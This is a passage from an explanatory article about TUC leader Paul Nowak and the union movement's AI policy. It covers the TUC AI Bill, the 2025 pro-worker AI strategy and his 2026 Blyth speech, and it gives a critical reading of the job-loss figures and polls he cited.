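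Nowak has both praised Labour governments and put pressure on them. Introducing the TUC's 2026 report, he welcomed the nationalisation of the railways and British Steel and the end of the two-child limit on benefits. But he wrote that too little of the government's work had "cut through" to voters, and called that May's election results disastrous. According to Jarvis (2026), in *What happened at TUC Congress?*, Burnham's arrival made the mood at Congress more hopeful, and delegates gave cabinet ministers a warm reception. Nowak said that Burnham had begun to give families "breathing space" but would have to face down vested interests to keep his promises.

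Two days after that speech, the government appointed Nowak to the Bank of England's Court of Directors. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor announces Bank of England appointments* (2026), his term runs until 31 August 2030 and his first meeting is on 22 October. The Court is the Bank's board and oversees its strategy, budget and risk, while a separate committee sets interest rates. Nowak took the seat Frances O'Grady had vacated, which kept a trade unionist on the board.

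The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, cites the post as further proof that union leaders serve government and business. It accuses Nowak of paying "lip service" to outsourced workers while union officials like him helped outsourcing contracts to grow, and complains that the TUC no longer states any opposition to higher military spending. The charge about outsourcing is weak, since the TUC does not award these contracts and cannot order a strike against them. The broader complaint that he is too accommodating has some force, because he settled for a dismissal threshold he had previously called unfair. He would presumably point to the new rights that came with it.

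Critics on the right think he has won too many concessions from Labour and that these have harmed employment. Nowak says that Reform UK would repeal the entire Employment Rights Act, but that its voters overwhelmingly support stronger rights at work.

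## How AI and workplace technology entered his agenda

*Make Work Pay* also promised workers a say over surveillance technology, but the Employment Rights Act left that for later. The TUC had been researching the subject since Nowak was deputy general secretary, though other people led most of that work. In February 2026 he devoted a speech to AI.

### From research to a model law

The TUC's first concern was algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, assess, discipline or dismiss workers. In November 2020 it published research in which fewer than a third of workers said their employer consulted them about new technology. The following March it published a legal report by the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who found large gaps in workers' protection. TUC policy staff ran the project as part of the employment rights work that Kate Bell then headed,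 and Frances O'Grady presented it in public. It was not among Nowak's responsibilities as deputy.

In September 2023, eight months after Nowak took over, the TUC set up an AI taskforce to turn this research into a draft law. Bell chaired it jointly with Gina Neff, a technology researcher at Cambridge. Its advisers included unions, lawyers, MPs from several parties and the industry body techUK. The TUC published the draft law, the TUC AI Bill, in April 2024, and Bell again led the launch. Nowak shared responsibility for the policy as general secretary, but Bell was in charge of it.

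The Bill covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as decisions on hiring, promotion and discipline. Cantwell-Corn's *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* summarises its main provisions. Before introducing a system, an employer would have to assess its effects on workers and consult them. Workers would be entitled to understand how it affected their pay, performance ratings and prospects. A person would remain accountable for any high-risk decision that software supported. Workers could also seek redress for harm and see the data collected about them.

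Suppose a warehouse uses software to score its packers on speed and errors. In December 2026, it dismisses a packer with three years' service because her score is too low.

| Stage | Current law | TUC AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrives | The employer assesses the risks to personal data, but need not always consult staff | The employer also assesses the effects on workers, and consults them |
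| After the decision | If no person was meaningfully involved, she can contest it and ask for someone to look again | She can get an explanation and a human review even if a manager approved the decision |
| At a tribunal | The employer must show a fair reason, and the tribunal considers whether it acted reasonably | She could also argue that the employer had relied unfairly on the software |

The biggest difference is in the second row. If a manager genuinely considers the score before dismissing her, the data protection rules on fully automated decisions do not apply. The employer could still defend the dismissal as reasonable, but she might struggle to find out how the software had calculated her score. A colleague with 14 months' service would be worse off, because he could not bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim before the new six-month threshold applies in January 2027.

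The Bill would mainly help people whose scores were wrong, or whose slow work had an explanation that the software did not account for, such as a faulty scanner or a disability. Employers could still score workers and dismiss the slowest, and a reviewer could look at the packer's case and reach the same conclusion.

### The 2025 strategy

By 2025 the TUC was also asking who would gain if AI made companies more productive. Adam Cantwell-Corn, its policy lead on technology, wrote a wider strategy for what it calls pro-worker AI, in which workers share the gains and help decide how employers introduce the technology. Bell fronted the launch on 27 August 2025, and the TUC quoted only her in its announcement.

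The strategy begins with the £22.5 billion a year that the government plans to spend on science and technology by 2028/29. The TUC wants unions to help direct research towards tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. It also wants the public sector to build its own AI systems by default, and companies that win public contracts to offer decent jobs and recognise unions. Unions would gain the right to bargain over new technology, and workers would elect a third of the directors at companies with more than 250 staff.

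Cantwell-Corn expected uneven effects on employment rather than a sudden collapse, and gave London's 105,000 private hire drivers as an example. The government estimates that self-driving vehicles could create 40,000 jobs in Britain, too few for all those drivers even if they had the right skills. He therefore also called for more training and better support for people between jobs.

### The Blyth speech

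Nowak (2026) set out much of this programme on 6 February 2026, at a conference in Blyth organised by the local Labour MP, Ian Lavery. Blyth, a port in Northumberland, is in the North East AI Growth Zone, where the government wants to concentrate data centres. He recalled that AI had been "pretty much the stuff of science fiction" when he was the TUC's regional secretary there.

Nowak said that AI could destroy jobs, deskill a generation of workers and deepen inequality, but that it could also raise productivity and help people to be more creative. He thought these claims only seemed contradictory, and that the outcome would depend on political choices. He compared the danger to the closure of mines and factories in the 1980s, which he said Britain must not repeat.

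Nowak was cautious about the data centres themselves. He asked how many good jobs they would sustain once the builders had left, what they would do to other industries' energy bills, and how much environmental damage they would cause. He warned politicians not to promise too much. The warning was relevant to Blyth because the battery company Britishvolt had promised about 3,000 jobs nearby before it collapsed in January 2023. But Nowak wanted the town to make the most of the investment, and suggested pursuing offshore energy and skills training alongside it.

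His slogan for government policy was "Intervention, Investment, Involvement". He proposed using public contracts to secure good jobs and training, and directing public research money towards socially useful technology. He also wanted to reduce the public sector's dependence on big technology companies.

For workers who lose their jobs, he suggested a universal learning allowance to give people an income while they took a college or university course. He also listed training subsidies, help to move into sectors short of staff, temporary wage subsidies and stronger unemployment insurance. For younger people, he raised the possibility of bringing back Education Maintenance Allowances, payments to teenagers from poorer families for staying in education.

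He called these options to explore, and did not cost or rank them. This matters because the measures have different aims. A wage subsidy keeps someone in a job that may be disappearing, while a learning allowance helps them leave it. Workers would need the measures most if job losses were large, but paying for all of them would then be expensive.

Nowak doubted that the present tax system could spread the gains from AI widely. He wanted companies to have an incentive to invest in new technology and everyone to benefit from it. The 2025 strategy was more specific, proposing wealth taxes and taxing capital gains at the same rates as income. It also suggested considering tax incentives that favour tools for workers over tools that replace them. But companies often cannot know in advance which kind they are buying, since software that helps an accountant this year may let the firm hire fewer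 accountants next year.

The last part of the speech was about workers' voice. Nowak endorsed the TUC AI Bill, called for new rights over technology, and said that writers, actors, artists and musicians needed protection for their copyright. He argued that unions represent both the people who develop AI and the people who must use it, so their knowledge should shape how it is introduced. He thought handling the change fairly was a bigger problem than the technology.

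### How strong are the job-loss figures?

Nowak told the conference, without naming a source, that four in ten bosses said AI was allowing them to cut jobs. His wording closely matches a 2025 survey by BSI, the British standards body, in which 41% of business leaders across several countries, including Britain, said AI was enabling them to reduce staff. The TUC's strategy cites a similar figure from the World Economic Forum, but that 40% is the share of employers who intend to cut jobs by 2030 because of automation. Neither survey measured how many jobs had been cut.

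He also cited a Morgan Stanley study as evidence that AI was costing the UK more jobs than it created. According to press reports in January 2026, the study found a net job loss of 8% over 12 months among British companies in five industries that had used AI for at least a year. These companies also reported productivity gains averaging 11.5%. The sample excluded firms that had not adopted AI, and managers may attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway. The TUC reports that payrolls shrank by 210,000 jobs, less than 1% of employee jobs, in the year to April 2026. That figure includes losses from every cause.

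Better evidence comes from a 2025 King's College London study, which the TUC used in its later evidence to MPs. Firms whose jobs were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average, and junior posts by 5.8%. This supports Nowak's warning at Blyth about entry-level jobs. Average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300, but some of that increase may come from having fewer junior staff, which raises the average even if nobody gets a rise. The study also measures exposure by what AI could do in a job, not by whether the firm uses it.

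According to The Independent's *Nearly two-thirds of young adults fear AI will take their jobs*, the Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could displace between one and three million private sector jobs over the coming decades. It expected unemployment to rise by much less, in the low hundreds of thousands, because AI would also create new jobs. It expected displacement to peak at no more than 275,000 jobs a year, compared with the 450,000 that Britain already loses in an average year. These forecasts date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

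### What workers told pollsters

The TUC launched its strategy with a poll by Survation, which questioned an online panel of 2,605 UK adults in July 2025. It found that 51% were concerned about the effect of AI and new technologies on their job, rising to 62% of workers aged 25 to 34. Half thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business over the future of AI, and 17% disagreed.

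The TUC described the 51% as "the public", while The Independent described them as working adults. The difference matters because many adults have no job to worry about. Even if all 2,605 people answered the question, the usual margin of error would be about two points, so the true figure could be just under half. The result for workers aged 25 to 34 is more striking than the overall 51%.

At Blyth, Nowak said that the "vast majority" wanted unions to have at least an equal say with business. If he meant this poll, he exaggerated, since the figure was half. He also said that just a quarter were happy with how employers were introducing technology, but the strategy gives that figure for voters who think investors' priorities should drive AI innovation. He may have had another poll in mind.

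In a survey of more than 1,000 workers by ACAS, the conciliation service, a much lower share, 26%, worried that AI would lead to job losses. Nowak responded in Morning Star's *Unmanaged AI disruption ‘not acceptable’, says TUC* that workers' concern was understandable but that "unmanaged disruption is not inevitable or acceptable". Bell used almost the same words at the strategy's launch. The two polls are compatible because the TUC's asked about any effect on a person's own job, while ACAS's figure covers only worry about job losses.

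In May 2026 the think tank IPPR (2026) published a survey in which one in five workers said AI was making their job worse, and half said they had no say in decisions about it. One in 25 said they had lost a job because of AI. IPPR's announcement does not give the sample size, survey dates or sampling method.

The last result looks too high. One in 25 of Britain's 34 million workers is about 1.4 million people, equal to all the jobs lost in three average years. Perhaps the sample was unusual, or people blamed AI for redundancies that had other causes. The other two results are easier to believe, because people know whether their job feels worse and whether anyone consulted them.

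IPPR also estimated that AI could eventually displace up to eight million jobs. This appears to be the worst case from its 2024 modelling, whose best case was no job losses. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, which is close to the TUC's position. IPPR also proposes a levy-funded account that workers could spend on training, legal help or union membership.

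In a comment issued with the report, Nowak said that AI "must be designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers". He argued that the Industrial Revolution had brought fifty years of stagnant wages and soaring profits until the labour movement won workers a larger share of the gains. Economic historians recognise a long period in which wages lagged behind output, but disagree about how long it lasted and what ended it. Wages were probably rising by the 1840s, when unions were still small and the TUC did not exist, so unions may have done more to secure workers' share of later growth than to start the rise in wages.

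### Objections and the government's response

Critics of the TUC's plans usually object that they would slow companies down. An employer would have to assess each high-risk system, consult staff, explain individual decisions and pay people to review them. Small firms would find this hardest. The Conservative government argued in 2023 that new legal requirements could hold back innovation, and asked existing regulators to oversee AI instead.

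Labour ministers also put speed first. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), the technology secretary described AI as a race that Britain had to win, while promising to help people through the changes. Nowak welcomed her promise at Blyth that the government would not leave communities behind. He also praised the government's new Future of Work Unit, which involves unions and the CBI, an employers' group.

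The TUC answered the objection about speed in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its July 2026 evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. It argued that British companies had adopted AI widely but not deeply, and had gained little productivity because they routinely left workers out. On this view, consultation makes adoption more successful, even if it delays the start, because staff know where a tool will help and can spot its mistakes.

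An example in the TUC's strategy supports this. When the Legal Aid Agency automated part of its payments to barristers in 2016, it did not consult its caseworkers. The system got 19% of claims wrong, while the caseworkers got 3% wrong, and a union rep helped to uncover the problem. The example is a good argument for asking staff before buying software, but it does not show that a legal duty to consult would be worth its cost in every workplace.

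Some of the TUC's evidence on productivity is also out of date. It cited a study by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR tested tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the far more capable coding agents available by July 2026. If AI now saves more time, employers have more to lose from delay, but workers also have a larger gain to bargain over.

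The evidence was stronger on pay set by algorithm. An Oxford University study found that after Uber introduced such a system in Britain in 2023, drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. At Blyth, Nowak had cited similar "dynamic pricing" as an example of algorithms driving down wages. Uber drivers might gain little from protections written for employees, which is another reason the TUC wants clearer rules on employment status.

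The government has adopted some of the TUC's language but few of its legal proposals. The TUC reported for its September 2026 Congress that ministers had made "pro-worker AI" a theme of their plans to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and had abandoned plans to weaken copyright protection. But they had not introduced the AI bill in Labour's manifesto or fully delivered the *Make Work Pay* promise on surveillance. The manifesto bill would not have met the TUC's demands anyway, because Labour had intended it to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, not employers. By December 2026 the TUC AI Bill was still only a proposal.

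Unions have had more success outside employment law. The government brought back the Public Services Forum, where unions and ministers discuss the public sector workforce, and restored the Union Learning Fund that September. Both were requests in the strategy. The Welsh government officially adopted TUC-led guidance on algorithmic management, according to the TUC's *General Council Report 2025* (2025).

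### Palantir and the NHS

In November 2026, the TUC applied its policy on public technology to the American company Palantir. Palantir leads the group that supplies software connecting data held by different parts of the NHS in England (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). Hospitals use the software for tasks such as scheduling appointments.

The contract is worth £330 million and its first term ends in March 2027, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, an article by EveryDoctor, a campaign group that opposes the company's role. On 16 November the health minister, James Frith, told MPs that the government would extend the contract to March 2029 while it held a new tender. Ministers said this would protect continuity of care.

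Ten days later, in *We're calling for an NHS-led alternative to Palantir* (2026), the TUC urged the government to put the NHS in control of its own technology. It cited the new Public Interest Test, which requires public bodies to consider whether they could do work better themselves. It also quoted an NHS data scientist and UNISON member who found Palantir's system complicated and poorly suited to daily use.

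This was a TUC position, although it fits Nowak's call at Blyth to tackle big technology companies' hold on public services. The criticism from users is useful but anecdotal, and the TUC published it to support a campaign. The government's point about continuity is reasonable, since the NHS could hardly build and install a replacement by March 2027. A two-year extension gives the NHS time to develop one, if ministers will pay for the staff.

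### AI in his Congress speeches and beyond work

AI has been less prominent in Nowak's messages to Congress. LabourList's *TUC Congress* (2025) reported his 2025 speech mainly as an attack on Nigel Farage and a demand for a windfall tax on banks. He opened his 2026 speech with outsourcing, employment rights and union membership. He wrote one sentence about AI in his introduction to that year's TUC report, saying it was already transforming industries and millions of jobs. Delegates went further on technology companies, backing a National Union of Journalists proposal for a 6% windfall tax on the largest of them to support news.

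Before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the TUC helped to organise an open letter from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories complained that the summit favoured big technology companies and focused on speculative future risks rather than the harm AI was already doing. The TUC and researchers at Queen Mary University of London have since won funding from the government's AI Security Institute to help workers identify risks from AI in their workplaces.

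At Blyth, Nowak raised energy, the environment and the power of technology companies as well as employment. He did not discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or help someone build weapons. He told his audience that AI was "not some other-worldly force", and that governments and unions could still decide how to use it.
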